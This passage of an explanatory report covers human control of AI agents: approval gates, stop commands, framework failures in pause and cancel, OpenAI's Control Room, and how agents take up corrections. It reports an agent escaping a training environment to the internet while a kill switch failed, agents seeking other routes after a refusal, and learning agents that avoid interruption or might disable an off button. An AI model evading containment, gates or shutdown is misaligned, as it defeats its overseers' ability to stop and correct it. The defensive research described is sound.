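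A visible failure made participants more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the faulty task came straight after one where the checks had failed, but 1 of 11 when one trouble-free task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues found that the difference remained after correcting for task difficulty, though its size is very uncertain with so few cases.

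### A race against the commit point

A stop prevents a harmful action only if the person notices the error and the command takes effect before the commit point. Let *N* be the time a person takes to notice an error once it is visible, *S* the time the stop command takes to work, and *W* the intervention window. The stop succeeds only if

$$N + S < W$$

Agents can make *W* very short. Wang and colleagues found incidents in which an agent completed consequential actions before anyone could reasonably have reacted.

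Consider an invented case. Omar runs a shop, and his agent addresses a confidential price list to the wrong supplier. The wrong address first becomes visible when the email joins the outgoing queue, where the mail system holds it for 30 seconds. A stop command takes 5 seconds to reach the queue, so Omar has 25 seconds in which to notice. Suppose that his noticing time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 seconds, which means that he is equally likely to notice in any given second if he has not done so already. His chance of stopping the email is

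$$P(N < 25) = 1 - e^{-25/60} \approx 0.34$$

If the mail system holds the message for a further 120 seconds, Omar has 145 seconds, and his chance rises to $1 - e^{-145/60}$, or about 91%. Another two minutes would raise it to 99%. With the original 30-second hold, even an instant stop command would give him a chance of only 39%. When people are slow to notice, a designer gains more from lengthening the hold than from speeding up the stop.

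The calculation optimistically assumes that Omar would eventually notice the error. Suppose instead that only 40% of users would ever notice it, roughly the share of hidden faults that Dissanayake's participants fixed. The original hold would then save 14% of users from the mistake, and the longer one 36%. No hold, however long, could save more than 40%. To protect more users than that, the designer has to make the error easier to see or have the agent ask about it.

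### Approving every step

An approval gate holds an action until a person allows or refuses it, so the person doesn't have to act before the agent does. The email stays in the queue until Omar answers, however long he takes. The simplest version puts a gate before every action, but it fails if people stop reading what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. An approval rate, like the reversal rate of an appeals system, means little unless we know what people were judging. If 97% of the requests were harmless, approving 97% would be about right.

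A controlled test gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, though they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, because it sells agents that work for long stretches.

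Other research suggests that people stop reading permission prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

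People supervise agents better when a prompt describes consequences. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, including an airport trip. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Each prompt stated in plain language what the agent wanted to do, with the recipient or amount. The 34 people who decided on each action individually blocked about 60% of the excessive ones, taking roughly eight seconds per action.

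That is much better than 13.6%, but the errors, participants and session lengths all differed. Fewer prompts did not help in Yan's study either. A second group of 44 people saw only ten prompts, because a model had already allowed eight harmless actions, and they blocked about 54%. How the action looked seems to have mattered more. In the group that had to review every action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked it to do, while only 21% let it announce the trip publicly.

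To reduce user fatigue, Anthropic lets a classifier, a model trained to sort actions into safe and risky, review actions in place of the user. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. In an earlier evaluation on 52 real cases where an agent had done more than its user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. In those cases, it usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. It could miss Ruth's mistake in the same way, since she had told the agent to move her trip.

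### Asking less often

If attention is scarce, an agent should spend it where a person is most likely to prevent a loss. Suppose an action has a probability *p* of being wrong, and a reviewer has a probability *d* of spotting the error. Let *L* be the extra loss if the action passes its commit point, and *c* the cost of asking, in time and delay. A gate is worthwhile when

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

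For an action the agent can easily undo, *L* is close to zero and a gate is mostly a nuisance. If fatigue also lowers *d*, as the test with 1,053 testers suggests, every unnecessary gate makes the necessary ones less effective. This is the main argument for putting gates only before steps that are hard to reverse. The designer still has to identify those steps, and whether a step can be reversed sometimes depends on what other people do next, as with releasing Ruth's meeting room.

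Leaving that choice to users did not work well in Yan's study. A third group of 35 people set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of excessive actions. Yan assigned some of this group without randomisation, so the comparison with the other groups is less reliable.

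*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that permission prompts show whether the user could recover from the action. It also warns against treating repeated approval as a preference, because people may approve out of habit, tiredness or pressure to finish.

#### Approving the plan

An agent can instead present its whole plan before it acts. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of individual permission requests. This does not prove that people read plans more carefully, since some of those rejections may be requests for a better plan. But they might, because a plan lets them judge what to do, which they are more likely to know than how to do it. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and only 20% of those on how to do it.

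Ruth might not have examined a request to call an airline's booking system, but she would probably have noticed a plan headed "Move trip from Wednesday 14 to Tuesday 13 October". However, a plan covers only what the agent expects. If the Tuesday flights had been full, the agent would have had to improvise without guidance from the plan Ruth had approved.

Long tasks may need checks along the way. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents and found that the participants mostly followed the same routine. They checked the result, searched the steps from the beginning for the first error, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest. Frequent checks waste time when the work is right, but infrequent checks mean a longer search for the error and more work to redo.

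Their model weighs these costs using the chance that each step succeeds. It works backwards from the end of the task to find, for each point, where the next check should go to minimise the expected total time. One example has five steps, with success rates of 70% for the first two and 85% to 90% for the others. After the first step, the model places checks after steps two, three and five, so steps four and five run without a check between them.

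In an experiment with 48 people, checks placed by Zhou and colleagues' model cut the time per task by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. But the model assumes that the agent can redo a faulty step, and it accounts only for time. It would treat sending an email to the wrong client much like cropping a photograph badly, so a designer would have to add gates at commit points separately.

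#### Delaying the action

A hold, as in Omar's case, delays an action that will go ahead unless someone objects. Unlike a gated email, a held one goes out if nobody responds. Holds suit actions that are usually right and lose little by waiting. They seldom need the user's attention, but they protect only people who look at the screen before the time runs out.

A delay can also cause problems later in the task. If the agent carries on while an email is on hold, it may take later steps as if the client had received it, but if it waits, a fare may rise in the meantime. Omar's 91% depends on an assumption about when users notice errors, so a designer would have to measure how quickly real users notice them before choosing how long to hold an action.

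#### Letting the agent decide when to ask

An agent can also pause when it finds an instruction unclear. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) built such an agent, *Morae*, for blind and partially sighted people, who may not see that a website offers several equally cheap products. Before each step, Morae generates questions about what the user might have left open and tries to answer them from the request, the page and its earlier actions. If an important question remains unanswered, it stops and presents the options.

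On 256 test tasks, half of which needed a pause, 59.7% of Morae's pauses were correct, and it made 69.8% of the pauses it should have. The figures for OpenAI's Operator, a commercial agent of the time, were 58.7% and 59.1%. Morae completed 45% of the tasks that needed no pause, while Operator completed 56%. Ten blind or partially sighted people then tried both agents. With Morae, they made more choices that matched their preferences (an average of 4.0, compared with 3.0 with Operator) but took longer (129 seconds, compared with 87). Peng and colleagues built Morae on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and current models may be better at judging when to pause.

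The harness can enforce some pauses without relying on the agent to detect its own uncertainty. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose blocking a tool call when a required input is missing, when the agent cannot confirm something the action depends on, or when the action makes a serious commitment that the user has not explicitly approved. The harness then reports what is missing, and the agent asks for it, runs one limited check or hands over to a person.

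In a preliminary test on 144 scenarios, this blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and left 75% to 92% of authorised tasks usable, depending on the model. The rule about commitments would have stopped Ruth's agent before it cancelled her flight. A check for missing inputs would not have stopped it, because the agent had filled in a date.

### Gates for Ruth's trip

No single design suits all of Ruth's actions, because their commit points differ. But they all depend on the same date, so the simplest protection is for the agent to ask her about it at the start. It can then order the steps so that she can still change her mind. The table applies if Ruth answers "Thursday".

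| Step | What the agent does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Read the instruction | Asks whether she means Tuesday the 13th or Thursday the 15th | Every later step depends on the answer |
| Buy the new ticket | Buys it, then tells Ruth how long she can cancel for free | She has 24 hours to correct a mistake |
| Email the client | Waits for approval, showing the old and new dates | The client may rearrange other appointments on reading it |
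| Cancel the Wednesday flight | Waits until the client agrees, then asks for approval | The airline makes the cancellation final at once |
| Release the room | Keeps Thursday, and gives up Wednesday once the client agrees | Nobody can predict when a colleague will take a free room |

With the steps in this order, the agent asks Ruth for one answer and two approvals. If she had to approve every step, she would have had at least six prompts by the time the agent reached the hotel step, several of them about actions she could easily have reversed. The drawbacks of this order are that Ruth's firm briefly holds two tickets and a colleague who needs the room on Wednesday has to wait for the client's reply.

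The opening question is the step most likely to fail, because an agent that is sure of the wrong reading will not ask it. Ruth's best chance to catch the error is then the approval request before the email. A request that reads "Send email to client?" makes it easy to say yes without checking, but "Ask client to move from Wednesday 14 to Tuesday 13 October?" shows her the mistake.

A hold in place of that approval would have had to last more than six minutes, because the agent queued the email at 10:04 and Ruth looked at 10:10. Adding two minutes to the existing 30 seconds, which worked well for Omar, would have released the message at 10:06:30. A ten-minute hold would have kept it until 10:14 and given her time to stop it. With an approval gate, it would still have been waiting at noon, although the client would have kept preparing for Wednesday in the meantime. Even a gate works only if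 it covers every route the agent could use to send the message, because agents often look for another way after a refusal.

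## Making a stop command take effect

Suppose Ruth had pressed Stop just after 10:04, while the email to the client was still on its 30-second hold in her firm's mail system. Whether the email stayed there would have depended on how far the stop command travelled. The command has to pass from the button to the harness, and from there to running tools, subagents and outside services, and an action can still go ahead at any of these stages.

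### From the button to the outside service

A harness can check for a stop command once per step, or before every tool call and every request to the model. Checking once per step adds less overhead, but Joshi warns that a tool call can still run between the stop command and the next check. Ruth's agent requested the email and the calendar edit in the same step. If she had pressed Stop just after the harness checked for that step, both would have gone ahead. Joshi also wants the harness to withdraw any approval requests still open, so that nobody can approve an action from a run that has ended.

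Tools that are already running are harder to stop. A command often runs as a separate process, which can continue after the harness has stopped waiting for it. Joshi found this fault in his own harness by pressing Ctrl-C, the usual keyboard shortcut for stopping a program, during a 30-second command. In all three trials, the harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and took effect. A harness can avoid this by killing the command and every process the command has started, though this loses partial work.

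Other tools run inside the harness's own process, and the harness can interrupt them only if they are asynchronous. An asynchronous tool gives up control whenever it waits for something, such as a website's reply, and the harness can cancel it at that moment. A synchronous tool keeps control until it finishes. *Airlock* (2026), a design for containing faults in groups of agents, lists the stop controls in several common toolkits for building agents. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, cancelling a run stops asynchronous tools but not synchronous ones. Microsoft's older AutoGen has the same limit.

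A stop command must also reach any subagents. *Airlock* reports that in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received a message keep working on it after someone cancels the run.

A harness cannot control outside services. The Model Context Protocol lets a harness ask a service to cancel a request, but the service "is not obligated to actually stop the work". In Ruth's case, stopping the agent would not have stopped the email, because the mail system already had it. The harness would also have had to tell the mail system to delete the message.

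### Pausing, cancelling, revoking and cutting off

People use "stop" for at least four different measures, which act on different parts of the system.

| Measure | What it stops | What may carry on | What is possible afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing the run | New tool calls | Tool calls already under way | The user can resume, because the harness keeps the run's state |
| Cancelling the run | New tool calls, and any running tools the harness can interrupt | Other running tools, and requests that outside services have accepted | The user can start again from whatever the harness saved |
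| Revoking credentials | New requests to the services concerned | Requests already accepted, and work on the user's own machine | The agent can no longer undo its actions on those services |
| Cutting off computing power | The model's output, or the whole machine running the harness | If only the model stops, tool calls it has already requested | Someone has to find out what was half finished |

Revoking an agent's credentials is useful when the harness may not obey a stop command, because the outside service then rejects the agent's requests. It isn't always immediate, since some access tokens remain valid until they expire. It can also prevent the agent from repairing what it has done. If Ruth's firm revoked the agent's access to the airline, the agent could not buy another ticket, but it also could not cancel the one for Tuesday.

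Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a way to make revocation reach subagents. Each subagent would hold only permissions that every agent above it also held, and permissions would expire. Removing a permission at the top would then remove it all the way down. The system could also narrow an agent's permissions during a run, so that Ruth's agent could keep searching for flights but not buy any. Tallam tested the component that makes these decisions, but not the full system on live agents.

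Cutting off the model can leave its most recent actions untouched, even though it appears to be the most drastic measure. Perez points out that halting the servers that run the model stops its answers, but the program around the model keeps running with tool calls already issued.

### Four promises and six frameworks

Most developers do not write a harness from scratch. They use a framework, a library that supplies the loop, the approval gates and the stop controls. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether these controls do what their names suggest. The study sets out four things that a person who uses them would expect:

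- While the run is waiting for approval, no action that the person meant to control takes effect.
- An action that the person rejects never happens.
- When the run resumes, each action happens only once.
- Once the harness has reported a cancellation or a timeout, nothing more takes effect.

None of the frameworks has a formal specification that guarantees all this. Khan infers the expectations from the names of the controls, the documentation and advice to developers. The LangGraph documentation, for example, describes pausing "graph execution", which suggests that the whole run pauses. The failures may therefore be bugs or deliberate design choices, but in either case the person who clicked "Reject" is mistaken about what it did.

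The tests used small programs with no language model, so only the framework's behaviour could cause a failure. Each program represented a consequential action by adding a line to a log at the action's commit point, so the log showed when the action happened and how many times. Khan decided in advance what would count as a failure and obtained the same results in at least three separate computing environments.

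| Framework | Another action takes effect during an approval pause | An action repeats on resuming | An action lands after cancellation | An action lands after the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
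| CrewAI | Has no gate before actions | No result | Yes | Yes |

#### Actions beside the gate

The most serious failure is that sibling actions, which the agent requests in the same step as the action awaiting approval, can run before the user decides. Suppose Ruth's harness requires approval only for payments, and the agent requests the €340 ticket and the email to the client together. The harness holds only the payment and shows Ruth a prompt. She sees the wrong date and refuses, but the email had already gone out while she was reading, and the client is now making room for the trip.

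Ruth could not have prevented this by answering faster. In Khan's tests, the sibling action finished before the framework returned control to anyone who could refuse it. This happened in all 20 trials at each of five pause lengths between zero and two seconds.

In a further test on LangGraph, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows, each with one approval gate. All 577 actions in the same step as the gate took effect during the pause. None of the 331 unconnected actions scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the gate on its own branch. A developer can therefore avoid much of the danger by giving every consequential action its own gate, or by scheduling it for a later step. However, separate gates have also had problems. Khan cites an open issue in which LangGraph reruns a step containing two approval requests after a person has answered only one.

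#### Repeats and late arrivals

The second failure, replay, occurs because LangGraph resumes a paused step by running it again from the beginning. If the step sends an email and then asks for approval to pay, approving the payment sends the email again. LangGraph's documentation describes this behaviour. Three other frameworks avoid it by recording completed work.

An orphaned action is one that takes effect after the user has cancelled the run. All five Python frameworks Khan tested produced orphaned actions when the tool was synchronous and ran on a worker thread, a separate line of execution within the program. In the three frameworks where Khan also tried an asynchronous version of the tool, that version stopped cleanly. The JavaScript framework LangGraph.js could not interrupt even asynchronous tools. A user pressing Stop cannot tell which type a tool is. The problem seems to have outlasted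 the versions Khan tested, since *Airlock* describes the same limit in a later release of OpenAI's SDK.

Timeouts fail in a similar way. The framework reports that a tool has exceeded its time limit, but the tool then finishes anyway. A harness that relies on the report may then repeat the action. The frameworks differed more in how they handled timeouts. OpenAI's SDK does not let developers set a time limit on a synchronous tool, which avoids offering a limit it could not enforce. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the tool had finished and its action had taken effect.

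### How often live agents leak

These tests show that the failures are possible. Khan then tested whether real models trigger the sibling failure by connecting four of them to LangGraph and giving each 300 runs on three tasks that tend to produce it. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, or 18%, a consequential action took effect during an approval pause. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 70B for 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26. DeepSeek's model had none because it always made its requests one after another.

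The 18% figure measures how often these models requested the consequential action alongside another call, on tasks likely to encourage such bundling. Every run where this happened leaked because Khan's program put the consequential action on a branch beside the approval request. If the program had put the action behind the approval request, the action would have waited. The figure is weak evidence of how often agents leak in ordinary use.

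On the more realistic tasks of τ-bench, an independent benchmark in which an agent handles retail and airline customers, GPT-4o and a Claude model tended to look things up in parallel and then make changes one at a time. None of the 71 turns with a consequential action also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o did combine two consequential actions in 9 of its 52 turns of this kind, while Claude never did. Khan concludes that the fault is latent, meaning that it exists in the frameworks but the models' behavior usually keeps it from causing harm.

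Those habits are weak protection because they depend on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs that required two independent actions, such as releasing software and notifying the team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Many tasks need at least two changes, including 45 of the 115 retail tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. A newer model might request actions together more or less often, and a developer who switches models would have no particular reason to check.

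Khan also found 13 public reports of developers running into faults of these kinds. Six involved replay, two involved cancellation and five involved the handling of parallel approval requests. None described a sibling action taking effect while someone was deciding. This may happen without people noticing, but the reports do not establish that it has happened outside a test.

### A gate outside the framework

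Khan argues that a framework has only three options if it runs actions in parallel and its approval gate pauses just one branch. It can make the other consequential actions wait too, which slows the run somewhat. It can let them proceed while the paused branch awaits approval, which is the sibling failure. Or it can require every action to get permission, just before it takes effect, from a component that does not follow the same schedule.

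Khan built a component of the last kind, called SoundGate. It runs as a separate program, and each tool has to ask it before acting. The gate goes through four questions in order:

1. Has someone cancelled this run? If so, it refuses the action, however late the request arrives.
2. Has it already released this action? If so, it refuses the repeat.
3. Has a person rejected this action? If so, it refuses again.
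4. Does the action need approval? If so, it holds the action until a person decides. Otherwise it releases the action.

With SoundGate, none of the 1,200 runs leaked. The gate blocked the failures Khan had found in all six frameworks, without changes to the frameworks' own code. To measure the overhead, Khan ran 20 customer-service conversations from τ-bench with automatic approval. The gate released all 20 legitimate changes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each, in conversations that lasted 30 to 40 seconds. This median excludes the time a person would take to decide, which would be nearly all of the delay in practice.

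The guarantee holds only if every consequential action passes through the gate. Connecting a tool to the gate takes about 20 lines of code, but a large company may have hundreds of tools, and most of the work is finding them all. If a developer forgets one, its actions bypass the gate and nobody receives a warning. Khan's remedy is to have the operating system block the tools from connecting to anything except the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time someone uses it. Tools that act by changing shared files need further restrictions.

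The gate also depends on the labels developers give to actions. It detects a repeated email only if the second attempt has the same label as the first. It holds only actions that someone has marked as needing approval, so if Ruth's firm had marked payments but not emails, SoundGate would have released the email to the client immediately. It also cannot recall an action after releasing it, so an approved payment is as final as it would be without the gate.

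### Stop controls in current products

A framework's faults matter only if the product offers a stop control. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others that carry out tasks autonomously had none: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n.

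Some stop controls are too crude for everyday use. On certain business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent or withdraw the agent from service. An employee who wants to stop one mistaken refund would have to halt everyone else's agents too, which is a strong reason to hesitate. Staufer and colleagues also found five agents whose users could not easily step in or redirect the work before it finished.

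The index records what companies publish, and its researchers did not test the controls. A product may have a stop button that its company has not documented, and the documented buttons may have any of the faults that Khan measured. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

#### OpenAI's Control Room

AI companies also need to stop agents inside their own research systems, where one organisation controls the model, the harness and the computers. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that in September 2026 OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop an agent that had reached the internet from a training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the company's kill switch failed.

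In November OpenAI described a new central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects every research workload that runs a model, including agents in training and evaluation. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. If the system itself fails, the models connected to it stop producing output.

According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), monitoring software, which can also pause a job by itself, sends Control Room the job's identification number. The next time the job requests model output, the servers check whether it still has permission and refuse the request if it does not. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the servers briefly store recent permissions to avoid checking each one afresh. OpenAI aims to make the stop immediate. The report describes the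 coverage more narrowly than OpenAI does, as all research on frontier models, with other research to follow.

The 35 seconds are OpenAI's own figure, counted from when a person or the monitoring software decides to intervene. They correspond to *S* in the earlier inequality and exclude *N*, the time needed to notice the problem. Even if the problem were noticed instantly, a 35-second stop would be too slow for an action with a 30-second window, like Ruth's email. Control Room also works by withholding the model's output, so by Perez's reasoning, a command the model had already requested could keep running after the cutoff unless something else ended it.

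Stopping everything when the control system fails is a suitable rule for research, where an outage mostly wastes time and money. It would be a worse rule for an agent halfway through a job that other people depend on.

### When stopping does harm

If Ruth had stopped her agent after it cancelled the Wednesday flight but before it bought the Tuesday ticket, she would have had no flight. Stopping a task partway can also cause problems inside a computer system. Joshi describes a run that someone kills just after it has taken a lock, a marker that keeps other programs away from a file while one program uses it. The lock remains after the run is gone, and the command that the run started keeps running.

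Stopping one part of a larger job can also disrupt the rest. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), a manager agent divides a task among several workers and can cancel any that are running. Cancelling a worker ends its process and discards its partial results. Any subtask waiting for those results then goes ahead without them, unless the manager changes the plan. The manager is therefore instructed to cancel workers that are hopelessly stuck or have obsolete goals, but not those that are merely slow.

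A safe stopping point is a moment when the agent could stop for good without anyone being worse off because the next step didn't happen. No action should be under way with an uncertain outcome, and the completed steps should make sense without the remaining ones. The EU's AI Act similarly refers to a system coming to a halt "in a safe state". Whether an agentic system has reached such a state depends on where somebody stopped it and what was preserved, but Perez found no legal instrument that addresses how to tell.

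Waiting for such a point has its own risk, because the agent may do more damage in the meantime. Let *p* be the probability that continuing to the next safe point causes further harm, *H* the size of that harm, and *D* the damage from stopping immediately. Waiting is better when

$$p \times H < D$$

Suppose Omar's agent is upgrading his shop's order database and needs another 20 seconds. Stopping now would take the shop offline for an hour and cost him €500. If he wants to stop because the agent has misspelt a product name, waiting does almost no harm. But suppose he has seen it sending customers' addresses to a stranger, and there is a 10% chance that the next 20 seconds will cause another €10,000 of harm. The expected loss from waiting is then €1,000, which is more than the €500 he would lose by stopping, so he should stop the agent at once.

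Omar can't do this calculation while the agent is running, so the designer has to prepare for both cases. An ordinary Stop button could block all new actions immediately but give the current one a few seconds to finish before ending it by force. A separate emergency control could skip the grace period. For the ordinary button, the harness would need to know which actions are safe to interrupt, such as a flight search, and which may not be, such as a database upgrade.

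The order of the steps also determines the number of safe stopping points. When the agent buys the new ticket before cancelling the old one, as in the plan with approval gates for Ruth's trip, she can stop it at any moment and still have a seat on a plane. The firm might pay for two tickets, but it can get a refund for one later.

After any stop, someone has to work out which actions took effect. *Agentao* (2026), a harness design, records an outcome for every action that starts: completed, failed or cancelled. Joshi's 30-second command shows why a harness needs a fourth outcome, "unknown", for actions it tried to stop but could not confirm had stopped. If Ruth had pressed Stop while the agent was buying the Tuesday ticket, the most useful message would have been that the Wednesday flight was gone, the new ticket might or might not have been bought, and the client had not been told anything.

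## How agents respond to being interrupted

If Ruth can only stop the agent, she may be left without a trip. At 10:03 she needs a way to tell it "I meant Thursday" and have it carry on with the right date. Many people who interrupt coding agents are also trying to redirect them. A harness can stop an agent without the model's help, but redirecting it depends on the model, which has to infer how the new instruction changes the rest of the task.

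### Changing the task midway

*KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes an assistant that accepts messages while it is working. The harness adds the user's message to the conversation just before it next queries the model. Any tool call under way continues, and the agent keeps the work it has done. If Ruth had sent her correction while the agent was buying the Tuesday ticket, the purchase would have gone through, but the agent would have read her message before writing to the client. If she had sent it a minute later, the agent would already have requested the email.

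After reading the correction, the agent has to change the date in its plan, identify which finished actions relied on the old date and decide what to do about each. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a programming case in which this goes wrong: a user corrects an assumption several turns late, and the model keeps repairing code that is still structured around the misunderstanding. The agent has to separate the decisions that still hold from the abandoned ones before it acts again.

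*From Watching to Steering* (2026) proposes letting users change or reject a single action in the record of a run and immediately see how this affects later actions. Ruth could then reject the choice of Tuesday and see that the ticket, the email and the calendar edit all depended on it.

### How well agents take up a change

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested how well web-browsing agents adapt to new instructions. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, has 165 tasks on websites that include an online shop, a forum and a map. For each task, a model rewrote the original request as an opening request and a later update. Together the two meant the same as the original, and the agent needed both to get the right answer. The updates were of three kinds:

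- An addition supplies a missing detail.
- A revision corrects a mistake, such as a wrong date.
- A retraction removes a requirement.

The researchers first ran each agent on the opening request alone and counted its actions. They then replayed the run and delivered the update 60% of the way through, so an agent that had taken ten actions received it after the sixth. They measured success with a curve:

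$$SR(k) = \frac{\text{tasks completed within } k \text{ actions of the update}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

*SR*(10), for example, is the share of tasks that the agent completes within ten actions of the update. A steeper curve means that the agent adapts faster.

After an addition, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of the tasks within ten actions and 55% within thirty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 44% within thirty actions and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 38%, while the models from DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral ended between 23% and 30%. Completion rates for all the models levelled off after about ten actions, so an agent that had not adapted by then seldom did so later.

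These figures do not show how many failures the interruption caused. Zou and colleagues compared the interrupted runs with runs that never received the update, not with runs that had the full request from the start, so the agents might have failed many of the tasks anyway. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2025 experiment that made that comparison in more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions arrived over several turns than when they arrived together. Those models were not using tools or changing files, so the loss for agents may differ.

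#### What an update costs

An addition changed the average number of actions by less than one for every model, but the models wrote more text, with Opus producing 8% more and Haiku 44% more. About 93% of Haiku's extra text came from tasks it failed both with and without the update. Depending on the model, only one to five of the 165 addition tasks failed with the update but succeeded without it.

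The researchers also sent up to three updates of mixed kinds. Opus's success rate rose from 21% after one update to 36% after two and 42% after three. A rise was to be expected, because each update supplied something the agent needed. However, DeepSeek's model did no better after the third update, even though that update completed the request.

Zou and colleagues conclude that weaker models cope worse when an update arrives late in the run. The evidence is shaky because their results for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical on every website at three of the four timings tested, which looks like a copying error.

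#### Acknowledging a correction without applying it

In one of the benchmark's tasks, the agent is comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user adds that the journey starts at Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent leaves the old starting point in the map's form and reports times for the wrong route. A user cannot rely on a reply such as "Understood, starting from Randyland" to know that the agent has taken up the change, and the form or the action itself is better evidence.

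The updates in InterruptBench only add information and leave the agent's earlier progress valid. An agent may have to correct a form, but it does not face the hardest part of Ruth's problem, which is finding and undoing actions that the update has made wrong, such as buying a ticket for Tuesday. The models tested date from 2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones, so the scores probably understate what current agents can do.

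Newer tests cover voice agents, which people often interrupt. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) tested whether five of them finished reporting their results after the user cut in. Their instructions required them to resume whether the user had asked for a pause or asked a question, but on average they did so in 74% of cases after a pause request and only 49% after a question. They also had trouble tracking what the user had already heard. If an agent assumes the user has heard all the audio it has sent, it will skip any information the user's device had not yet played when the user interrupted.

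### Learning from interruptions

An agent that can use a correction might still have a reason to avoid one. Researchers studied this problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number that the agent's designer assigns to outcomes.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it receives nothing for the trip. In a simplified version of the example, a trip outside is worth 0.5 on average, which is less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though its designer considers fetching boxes more important. Another agent might learn to disable the button used to shut it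 down.

An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions do not distort what it eventually learns. Even after many interruptions, it should learn to act as well as it would if nobody were going to interrupt it again.

Whether an agent meets this standard depends on how it learns. Two classic algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of how much reward will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, they move the estimate towards a target:

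$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

In both, *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation and γ is a discount on later rewards. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available next, regardless of what the agent does. Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent takes next, even if a person forced it.

Suppose the robot has just gone outside, where carrying a box is worth 1 and a forced shutdown is worth 0. Ignoring the discount, Q-learning assigns going outside a value of 1, because it uses the value of the best available action, carrying a box. Sarsa averages over the actions actually taken, including forced shutdowns, and gets 0.5, so the robot learns to prefer sorting, which is worth 0.6. Orseau and Armstrong's modified version, Safe Sarsa, corrects this by updating the estimate after an interruption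 with an action the robot would have chosen for itself.

The guarantee applies only in the long run, in a world with a finite number of situations, and only if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. If interruptions always succeeded, they could prevent some of that exploration. The proof therefore allows a press of the button to fail at first, which is hard to accept in an emergency stop, and the chance of success approaches 100% only as learning continues.

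It is also unclear how far the result extends to current agents. Developers now commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) notes that these methods share Sarsa's problem, although a simple change sometimes fixes it.

An agent that learns as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to prepare for an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong leave open how to train an agent that accepts a scheduled shutdown and also gets its work in order beforehand. Ruth would want that preparation too, since it might lead her agent to buy a new ticket before cancelling the old one.

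### The off-switch game

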